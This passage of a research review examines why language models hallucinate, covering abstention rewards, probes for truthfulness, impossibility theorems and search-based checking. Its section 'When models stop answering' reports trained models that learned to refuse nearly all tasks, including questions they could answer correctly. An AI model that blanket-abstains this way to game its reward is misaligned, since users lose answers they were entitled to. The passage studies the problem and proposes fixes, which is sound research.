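| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

This is the most direct support for the incentive account, because the models and training questions stayed the same and only the reward differed. The accuracy reward nearly eliminated abstention and increased errors in three of the four settings. The three-way reward reduced errors to 13% to 21% of questions. Compared with the accuracy reward, it prevented three to eight errors for every correct answer lost.

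The models abstained selectively. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after three-way training and was wrong the other 15.5%. Some of the other versions were wrong on nearly all of these questions. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Llama's error rate also fell, from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

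Imitation training also increased errors. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on reference answers, with no reward, its average error rate without documents rose from 61.4% to 78.7%. This fits the fake-citation study, in which most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. If every training example contains an answer, the model learns to answer every question, including those it can't answer correctly.

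Developers can adjust how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15% of questions when abstaining lost half a point, 24% when it earned nothing and 34% when it earned half a point. The error rate fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. Accuracy slipped only from 58% to 57% between the first two settings, but dropped to about 51% in the last. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that, across several models and datasets, changing this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

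A rule even more generous to abstaining can work. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an honest expression of uncertainty earned 1 point, the same as a correct answer, and an error earned 0. A model could get a perfect score by never answering, yet Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia dataset, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. According to the paper, keeping the answers the model is sure of and abstaining on the rest earns a high reward with the least change in behavior. If all of a model's answers to a question are already correct, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to replace them.

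A three-way reward gives the model less information about its confidence than a calibration reward does, because it only distinguishes between answers above and below one threshold. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with half a point for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, ten times that of the model trained with the Brier score.

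### When models stop answering

Rewarding abstention can lead a model to abstain on nearly every task. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter coding model earned 1 point for a program that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed and 0.1 for abstaining. By the end of training, it abstained on 97.5% of the validation tasks, solved 1.5% and gave wrong programs for the other 1%. It also abstained on all 400 tasks taken from another benchmark.

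With these rewards, attempting a task earns more on average than abstaining only if the chance of success is above 10%. Suppose a model can solve 5% of tasks but can't tell which ones. It earns an average of 0.05 points per task by attempting everything and 0.1 by attempting nothing, so successful training will teach it to always abstain. If the model could pick out the 5% of tasks it can solve, it would earn 0.145 points by attempting only those. A model that seldom succeeds therefore gains from attempting tasks only if it can tell which ones it has a good chance of solving.

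This calculation may not fully explain the coding result. Before training, the model gave wrong programs about 62% of the time, so its success rate could have been well above 10%. The training method, GRPO, may have contributed. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth is an abstention, the abstention gets the same boost whether it earned 0.1 points or a full point. On tasks that the model couldn't solve, the small reward may have pushed it toward abstention as strongly as a large one would have. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

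Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that models can stop answering questions they know. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, with a penalty for errors that made answering everything a losing strategy on average. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

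The collapse spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. The model's decision to answer depends partly on a general tendency to answer any question, and losses on hard questions lowered that tendency. Che and colleagues confirmed this by removing the reward signal from the hard questions alone. The median probability of answering the easy ones then stayed at 100%.

Recovery is difficult because a model that never answers never receives the points that some answers would earn. The push from the reward is multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when s is 0.001. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty is multiplied by the same factor, so its pull back toward the original model fades along with the push from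 the reward.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly. It stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then started again, so the collapse isn't always permanent. But a developer who watched only the average reward might miss the problem, because the reward rises toward zero as the model stops making mistakes.

*KARL* (2026) also describes a collapse into abstention under a fixed three-way reward, in a pilot study on factual questions. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Imitation training can have a similar effect without any reward. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to say "I don't know" to training questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2%, compared with 83% for the original model.

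The TruthRL models didn't collapse. Che and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty was small, at 1 point, and answering may have earned more reward on average than refusing in the training data. That explanation fits the CRAG results with documents, where both models started with more correct answers than errors. It fits less well without documents, where both started with more errors than correct answers but still answered 55% (Llama) and 34% (Qwen) of the questions after training. Another difference is that Che and colleagues made their models choose between answering and refusing in the first word of the reply, and didn't test refusals in ordinary prose.

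When answers have become rare, GRPO's rescaling also cancels out the size of the penalty for wrong answers, for the same reason that it can magnify a small reward. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but Che and colleagues show that training would instead favor any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who copies a strict scoring rule from a benchmark into training could therefore get a model that is much less cautious than the rule requires.

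Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and is scored on its accuracy and its confidence, much as in Damani and colleagues' method. Software withholds low-confidence answers only after training. Che and colleagues also argue that accuracy should have more weight than calibration in the score. With equal weights, a calibrated model with probability p of answering correctly has an expected reward of p², which is almost flat near zero. A model that gets nearly everything wrong and reports low confidence therefore gains little reward from a small improvement in accuracy.

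On the same mixture of questions, this approach raised the share that the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer, after applying the threshold, from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small added program to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so they did not show that the model could state its confidence in words.

### What developers can do without the leaderboards

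A developer chooses the training questions, how answers are scored and the training method, and can change all of them without permission from the people who run leaderboards. Most of the TruthRL team worked at Meta, so at least one large company had staff who knew how to do this by September 2025. The experiments therefore support Kalai and colleagues' view of the effect of rewards, but weaken the case for waiting until the main benchmarks change.

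The benchmarks still affect whether such a change helps or hurts a model's ranking. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, the TruthRL models would have scored 6 to 10 points lower than the same models trained to guess. If the leaderboard deducted a third of a point for each error, they would have scored higher in all four settings.

Calibration rewards largely avoid this loss because the model never abstains. In both of the main experiments by Damani and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than one point. A developer could submit every answer to a leaderboard and show users only the answers with high enough confidence. Users would benefit only if the developer also chose to display the confidence or act on it in the product.

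It is less clear how well these rewards would work in the largest commercial assistants. The main training experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tasks whose answers a program or another model could check. Many requests, such as a summary of a legal dispute or advice about a symptom, have no single reference answer. Somebody still has to judge the responses to them during training, and if the judges don't check the facts, the reward may again favor the answer that sounds most certain.

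## The argument that the architecture is at fault

Rewards can teach a model to abstain, but the model also needs information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer has no such information. In their December 2025 rebuttal of Kalai and colleagues, they blame the design of the network and conclude that no change to tests or rewards can remove the cause. They had already set out the theory in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), which describes hallucination as "a diagnostic feature of architectures that generate coherence without grounding".

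### The argument step by step

The rebuttal has four steps:

1. A transformer models text, not the world. It places "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together because the words often occur together. Its training objective rewards likely text, whether or not the text is true.
2. A transformer must always continue the text. It computes the next token every time, so it never chooses between answering and staying silent.
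3. A transformer has no internal mark of ignorance. Where the training data are thin, it gets only a weaker statistical signal, which it can't distinguish from a missing fact. It fills the gap with something plausible.
4. Incentives therefore affect the style of what a model generates but not the cause of its hallucinations. Only an external system that checks claims and forces abstention can prevent them.

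Ackermann and Emanuilov expect this process to produce invented details about obscure people and references to papers that don't exist. Both errors are common, but the pretraining bound also predicts errors on rare facts, so they aren't evidence for one account over the other. The accounts differ on whether a model can learn to avoid such errors.

### Learning from text

Pretraining rewards likely text rather than truth, but that objective doesn't determine what a network learns. A model that reliably completes "The capital of France is" has learned some information about France, though Ackermann and Emanuilov would call this a dense pattern of word associations rather than knowledge. For hallucinations, the label matters less than whether a model's internal activity differs between true and false statements, which researchers can measure.

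It is also unclear why the transformer in particular should be at fault, since Kalai and colleagues' analysis of pretraining doesn't rely on transformers or even on next-word prediction. It covers any method that fits a probability distribution to text. They add that generating one word at a time is statistically no more significant than people speaking one word at a time. An architecture can add errors of its own, but replacing the transformer with another network trained on the same objective would not remove the errors their theorem describes.

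### "I don't know" is also a continuation

A transformer must produce a next token, but this doesn't force it to state a falsehood, because the tokens can spell out "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection. They describe abstention as "just another token sequence", which the model has learned to produce in contexts resembling those where it appeared in training. They argue that the model hallucinates when those contextual cues are missing.

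Abstention may work this way, but that doesn't mean it must be unreliable. The cues could include anything that predicts an error, such as an unfamiliar name or a weak signal for every candidate answer. A barometer doesn't understand rain, but people still use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A model's abstentions can be useful in the same way if it tends to abstain when it would be wrong. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's abstentions avoided nearly ten errors for every correct answer lost.

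The argument therefore depends heavily on its third step. If nothing inside a model distinguishes its likely errors from its correct answers, training it to abstain will remove the same proportion of each.

### Signals of truth and uncertainty

Researchers have looked for such signals since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of tasks to estimate whether the models' own answers were right. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that these estimates got worse on unfamiliar tasks but still generalized fairly well.

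Later work often used probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. Hidden states are the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that they also worked on a subject left out of training. When Levinstein and Herrmann later repeated the test with small changes, such as adding "not" to the statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

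Azizian and colleagues at Apple tested how well probes trained on one task work on others. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe is a direction in the model's hidden states, so they could compare the directions learned from different datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, most pairs scored below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, scored above 0.7.

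Probes transferred better between datasets with similar directions (a correlation of 0.59). Transfer was fairly good among the factual-recall datasets, including SimpleQA, but there was little to or from biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets did not generalize to the seventh, but one trained on all seven did only slightly worse than separate probes for each. A developer who knows what users will ask can therefore train a single probe on those tasks in advance.

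Other attempts to build a general detector have had mixed results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance outside the training data, even on question-answering tasks with a similar structure. More elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over simple linear probes. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports a signal that carried over to a hallucination benchmark covering questions, dialogue and summaries. On this benchmark, the method had the highest average accuracy on all four models tested, but it was compared only with other training-free methods.

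Naboulsi's fake-citation study gives an especially clear example of a strong but narrow signal. Naboulsi trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements and tested it on the hidden states of Tülu-3-8B, a small open model. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen item of one kind above a randomly chosen item of the other kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

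| Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | Other true and false statements | 0.947 |
| True and false statements | Real and fake references | 0.434 |
| Real and fake references | References from other questions | 0.886 |

The general probe failed on references at every layer of the network, never scoring above 0.528. Question difficulty didn't explain the success of the probe trained on references, since a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522. So the model's hidden states differed between real and fake references in a way that the general probe missed. Naboulsi adds that this doesn't show the model knows a reference is fake.

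A detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of an "observer" model as it processes another model's text. They scored 0.894 across all tasks combined and 0.859 when averaged by task type. The benchmark tests whether a response is supported by its source documents, which is easier to judge from outside than whether a fact recalled from memory is true. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the original model could detect in itself, but it shows that a transformer's hidden states can help separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

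These findings contradict the claim that ignorance has no internal correlate, at least if any signal that predicts errors counts as one. They support the weaker claim that nobody has found one signal that works for every kind of question, so a model that learns to abstain on trivia may still invent legal citations.

### Whether incentives change only style

Information inside a model won't prevent errors unless it affects what the model writes. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models' stated confidence contained useful information that did not affect whether they answered. Training can narrow this gap. In the TruthRL experiments, models trained with a reward that favored abstaining over errors gave far fewer false answers than those trained for accuracy, though they still gave some. This seems to be more than a change of style, because a user who would have received a false answer now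 gets an abstention.

Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that incentives may make guesses less frequent. They object that some hallucinations will remain, and the results above support this. But Kalai and colleagues propose new scoring rules to reduce hallucinations, and a remedy can be worth adopting even if it leaves some errors.

According to the rebuttal, hallucination also persists "even when incentives encourage abstention". The evidence comes from *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, in which Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on questions about US rivers, replacing its wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". Afterward, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. They call this barely better than chance, but chance is 50% only if abstaining is appropriate on half of the questions.

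A bigger problem with using this result against incentives is that the experiment did not test a change in them. The model imitated examples and received no reward or penalty for its own answers. The training also seems to have gone badly. A second version of Gemma, fine-tuned on the correct answers, got only 8.5% right, down from 16.7% before training. Both figures are below the 20% that Ackermann and Emanuilov give for random guessing. They suggest that other training settings might have reduced the damage.

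### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov's own remedy, the Licensing Oracle, checks a model's claims against a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Colorado River, traverses, Colorado". The system works in five stages:

1. It retrieves the part of the graph relevant to the question.
2. A language model writes an answer using the retrieved facts.
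3. Another program extracts the answer's claims as triples.
4. The Oracle checks that each triple is in the graph and breaks none of seven logical rules. One rule, for example, is that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
5. If every claim passes, the user sees the answer. Otherwise, the system replies "I don't know".

The main test used a graph of 118,047 triples about US rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. A smaller test asked which philosophers had influenced one another.

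| System | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone (rivers) | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemini with ordinary document retrieval (rivers) | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Oracle (rivers) | 16,626 | 89.1% |
| Graph retrieval with the Oracle (philosophers) | 595 | 89.0% |

The Oracle let no false answers through in either domain, and every abstention counted as appropriate, so the remaining 11% of its responses were presumably abstentions. Ordinary retrieval had no mechanism for abstaining, so most of its remaining 10.5% were probably wrong answers. Replacing those with "I don't know" with almost no loss of accuracy would be a real benefit, but Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each test only once and on different numbers of questions.

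The comparison also illustrates the incentive problem dismissed in the rebuttal. On a leaderboard with binary grading, ordinary retrieval would rank equal to or slightly above the Oracle, so the Oracle's developers would get no credit for eliminating the false answers.

### How much follows from the design

The Oracle's perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The system abstains when the graph doesn't support a claim, and the evaluation counts those abstentions as appropriate. The system can't give an unsupported answer, because the program blocks every answer that isn't in the graph. The scores would be perfect even if the language model wrote triples at random. They also depend on the evaluation's assumption that claims are extracted perfectly.

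A third perfect score is more informative. Every answer the Oracle approved was correct, which the design doesn't guarantee, because a claim can be in the graph without answering the question. However, the reference answers come from the same structured data as the graph, so the score measures agreement with that data. An answer that repeated an error in the data would count as correct. This matters in practice because a language model supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly alternative names and missing measurements. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge the circularity.

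The Oracle also rejected only 50% of the claims that broke its logical rules, although the published algorithm should reject all of them.

A knowledge graph such as DBpedia also comes from text, since it is extracted from Wikipedia. If learning from text cuts a transformer off from the world, it is not obvious why adding a graph made from text should restore the connection. The graph's practical advantage is that a program can look up a triple and find that it is missing, whereas a neural network always assigns it some probability.

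That boundary is also the Oracle's main limitation. If the graph had no entry for the PGGB software, the Oracle would correctly abstain when asked what the name stands for, but it would also block a model's true answer. The Oracle checks triples one at a time, so it may reject a sound conclusion drawn from several facts. It can't handle facts that change over time, and it isn't meant for open-ended conversation or creative writing.

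The check can also approve a true statement that misleads the user. For example, Texas has its own Colorado River. If a user asks how long that river is and the model gives the length of the more famous one, the check will approve the answer because the triple is in the graph. The published check tests whether a claim is supported, but not whether it is about the river the user meant. Ackermann and Emanuilov list "Which Colorado?" among the questions the Oracle can't yet resolve.

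Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with a trivial system built from a database and a calculator. Both systems avoid hallucinations by answering only what they can look up or compute. Kalai and colleagues conclude from this that hallucinations aren't inevitable, while Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that a transformer needs outside help. The two conclusions are compatible, because the first concerns any system that answers questions and the second concerns a transformer working alone.

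Neither example shows that outside help is the only option. Ackermann and Emanuilov call the Oracle "necessary and sufficient" for structured facts, but also write that other architectural approaches remain possible. Their experiment could show at most that the Oracle is sufficient for facts in a complete and accurate graph.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers argue that hallucinations are inevitable on mathematical grounds. The best-known result is from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Mohsin and colleagues present a version in their November 2025 paper on the limits of language models. In their version, for any set of models that a computer can list one after another, there is a computable "ground truth" that every model in the set gets wrong on at least one input.

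The proof uses diagonalization, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. It numbers the models and the questions, then defines the true answer to each question as the opposite of the output of the model with the same number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Truth" | No | Yes | No |

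Each model is wrong on the question where its answer is in bold, and the same construction works for an infinite list of models. But the "truth" here is designed to contradict the models. The theorem shows only that, for any such list, one can define a world in which every model gets some answer wrong, which doesn't mean that every model must be wrong about actual birthdays or rivers.

The theorem's proof counts any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A model that always abstained would never state a falsehood, yet by this definition it would hallucinate on every question with a different defined answer.

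Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many inputs. Their proof assigns question *k* to model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model again gets only one question. The proof is easy to fix by assigning questions to models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on, which gives every model infinitely many questions. The repaired proof still counts abstentions as hallucinations.

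Another of their theorems concerns a real problem, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can solve it in general. Any model that answers yes or no in every case must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would make it a perfect solver.

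The theorem assumes that the model can't abstain. A program could run the code for an hour, report that it halts if it does, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never give a wrong answer. Mohsin and colleagues themselves write that refusing to answer such a question reveals "incompleteness", whereas attempting an answer leads to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat computationally hard questions similarly, counting "I don't know" as a valid response when someone asks a model to decrypt a message it can't feasibly decrypt.

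Mohsin and colleagues also prove limits based on memory and data. A model of fixed size can't reproduce every possible function, because there are more functions than models of that size. They say that to learn *m* independent, random facts, a model needs on the order of (*m*/ε²)·log(*m*/δ) examples to keep its error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ.

That formula overstates how many examples are needed, because its proof treats a sufficient number as a necessary one. A lookup table built from one example of each fact makes no errors, yet the number the formula requires keeps growing as ε approaches zero. The formula does rest on a sound idea, that arbitrary facts have to be learned one by one. But this implies only that a model will lack some facts, and it can avoid errors on those facts by abstaining.

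Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) study a different limit, which applies to models that generate text without answering a particular question. As Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem, it covers broad classes of languages and models that generalize beyond their training data. Here too, a model can avoid hallucinations, meaning invalid outputs, but only by failing to produce the full range of valid ones. The summary does not include an estimate of how much of that range a practical assistant would lose.

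None of these theorems applies only to transformers. Mohsin and colleagues state that their diagonalization results hold for any architecture, and no computer program can solve the halting problem. Yet Ackermann and Emanuilov cite Xu and colleagues to support the view that hallucination is an inevitable consequence of the transformer. If the theorem did show that, it would apply equally to a system with a Licensing Oracle, which is also a computer program. The Oracle avoids this result by abstaining, and a language model that can tell when to abstain can avoid it too.

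### The reply that only base models must hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues respond to claims of inevitability by arguing in their preprint that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their bound applies to models that remain calibrated after pretraining, and post-training can break that condition. OpenAI writes in its summary that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

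Ackermann and Emanuilov's rebuttal simplifies OpenAI's position. It attributes to OpenAI the claim that hallucination is "not inherent to the architecture" and results primarily from bad incentives. But much of OpenAI's preprint explains how errors arise in pretraining, before any benchmark has rewarded a guess. The preprint also covers errors caused by poor models, such as a trigram model that can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind". The architecture is at fault in that case, and no scoring rule would fix it.

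Ackermann and Emanuilov have more reason to object to the later Nature version, in which Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, since they also suggest in the same paper that neural networks store publication titles less reliably than a database does.

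The rebuttal also accuses OpenAI of a category error in treating a statistical system as though it had beliefs and could choose to bluff. The preprint compares models to students and describes a test-taker's "beliefs", which invites this reading. But the incentive argument doesn't depend on models having anything like beliefs, because a developer who selects models by accuracy will favor those that guess either way.

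The reply by Kalai and colleagues leaves open whether a model can avoid hallucinations and still be a useful general assistant. Their database avoids them because every question is either in it or not. A language model has no such list and must rely on signals of whether it knows the answer, which work well for some kinds of question and poorly for others. Until those signals improve, a developer who wants fewer false answers from the model alone will also lose some correct ones.

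## Search, retrieval and external checking

When a model can't reliably detect gaps in what it learned in training, it can often look up the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Web search in a chat assistant works in much the same way but draws on the internet. Both remove many errors that come from missing knowledge, but the system still has to find the right source, and the model has to report that source accurately.

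### From query to citation

Suppose a user asks an assistant with web search what PGGB stands for. The system goes through five steps:

1. The model decides to search and writes a query, such as "PGGB meaning".
2. A search engine returns a list of pages.
3. The software copies passages from the best matches into the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer. The passages in the prompt make "PanGenome Graph Builder" a much likelier continuation.
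5. The model adds a citation linking its claim to a page.

If the search finds nothing useful, the model may still invent an answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) tested a similar situation by asking models for a figure that was missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. A newer Claude model, Fable 5, scored 100% when it ran as an agent.

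The search may also find the wrong source, such as a page about another organization with the same initials, or a page that repeats an earlier hallucination. The model can then report the page accurately and still give a false answer.

Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model can misread it or add details that aren't there. The citation may then point to a real and relevant source that doesn't support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". Checking only whether the paper exists would miss this error, because the paper is real but stresses that the answers should not change over time.

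### How much search helps on easier questions

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an August 2025 report on the model's testing and safety, compares hallucination rates with and without search. OpenAI ran GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, on three tests of long factual answers under both conditions. The table shows the results.

| Test | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
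| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search reduced errors on all three tests, but there were few errors to fix on the two LongFact tests. Fan and colleagues point out that such tests tend to cover topics that are well documented on the web, so a model is likely to have learned about them in pretraining.

Error rates were higher in real ChatGPT conversations, even with search on. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, an earlier reasoning model, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Both models could search, so access to search does not explain the difference.

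Google's FACTS benchmark has one part that tests what models can answer from memory and another that lets them search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the scores for three models:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of search. The model with the lowest score from memory had the largest gap, at 43 points. Abstentions count as failures here and may account for some of that gap, since Claude Opus 4.5 also left many SimpleQA questions unanswered.

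OpenAI's 2026 system cards use a different test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI reported substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from search.

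### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model, acting as the user, generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. The prompts include instructions to cite sources for factual claims.

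To limit costs, the researchers tested each model on 100 questions from each of the first three fields and all 200 coding questions. They checked up to five claims per reply. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist, if its details were wrong, or if it didn't support the claim. They judged each coding reply as a whole and counted it as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that didn't exist, such as `read_jsonl`, a function missing from the pandas library.

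HalluHard's definition of hallucination depends on citations, unlike the one used so far. A true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination, but a false claim copied accurately from an unreliable page may not. The rates without search are especially high partly because the models had to recall their references from memory.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking: search off / on | Claude Opus 4.5: search off / on |
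|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% / 35.6% | 44.8% / 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% / 52.6% | 84.0% / 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% / 48.8% | 85.6% / 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% / 15.8% | 25.7% / 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% / 38.2% | 60.0% / 30.2% |

Search clearly reduced hallucinations on average, halving the rate for Claude Opus 4.5. With search, the rate rose for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Opus in coding, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Each legal figure comes from at most 1,500 claims and each coding figure from 600 replies, so differences of two or three points are within the margin of error.

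Search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing unsupported claims. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share of claims unsupported by the cited source fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus.

One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedia-like pages. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Opus made fewer unsupported claims. If so, Opus's lower rate partly reflects choosing sources that are easier to read, and someone who needs evidence from the original papers might benefit less from it.

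Depending on the model and the field, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later in the conversation. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, so its earlier errors become part of the prompt.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools adopted retrieval early because lawyers need to cite real cases. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that leading AI legal research tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study first appeared in 2024, so it describes products built on an earlier generation of models.

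HalluHard provides newer results on many of the same questions. Fan and colleagues took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the earlier study and generated the other 50 from past bar exams. With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus hallucinated about a third of their legal claims.

That figure isn't directly comparable to the worst result in the older study, though the two look similar. Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted claims, and one answer can contain many claims. The newer test also includes follow-up questions and requires citations. Most importantly, it covers general-purpose models with web search, not commercial tools connected to legal databases, so it can't show whether those tools have improved.

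More reasoning generally reduced GPT-5.2's hallucinations on legal questions, but search did not. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate barely changed, staying between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. A law firm can't assume that search or a higher reasoning setting will reduce errors in the model it uses.

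### Checking claims after the answer

Answers can also be checked after the model has written them. Fan and colleagues built such a checker to grade replies in HalluHard. A language model splits a reply into separate claims, then searches for evidence on each one. It searches up to five times per claim and usually opens up to two web pages and one PDF each time. The software selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a model judges whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

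SAFE, an older checker, uses only the short snippets from search results rather than the full source. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is deeper in the document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. The table compares three automatic checkers with the consensus of two human annotators on more than 120 claims about research papers.

| Checker | Agreement on whether the reference is correct | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
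|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The two annotators agreed on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of judgments about support, so some disagreement is unavoidable. All three checkers were better at spotting bad references than unsupported claims, which are the most common errors remaining after search.

The value of a checker depends on how many errors there are to catch. Suppose it judges 88% of claims correctly, whether or not the source supports them, and the product withholds every claim it rejects. (The published agreement figures don't show whether the checker is equally accurate on both kinds of claim.)

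| Per 100 claims | If 30 are unsupported | If 3 are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims withheld | 26.4 | 2.6 |
| Unsupported claims shown | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Supported claims withheld by mistake | 8.4 | 11.6 |

In the first case, the checker blocks about three bad claims for every good one, but in the second it blocks more than four good claims for every bad one. A checker that works well on obscure legal questions could therefore make a product worse on everyday ones, unless it only flags doubtful claims for a person to review.

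A checker of this kind looks for support in a source, so it can approve a false claim if the source is wrong. It also doesn't look for important facts that the answer left out. Checking isolated claims works poorly for code, because a function that a web search can't find may be defined elsewhere in the same program.

Automatic checking is cheap compared with human work. For ten replies, the searches cost about $0.11, and the rest of the cost was for the language model that judged the claims. In total, this cost about a third as much as using OpenAI's model with web search and took a similar amount of time. Human annotators needed around 10 hours to check the same number of replies. For a chat product, the delay may matter more than the price, because a reply can contain a dozen claims and each may require several searches.

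Checks that don't use outside sources also require extra computation. Şenol's method, in which a model rates its confidence in the information a question requires, takes three or four model calls per question instead of one. The two-sample consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested involves generating two answers and comparing them. These methods avoid the errors that retrieval can introduce, but they can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

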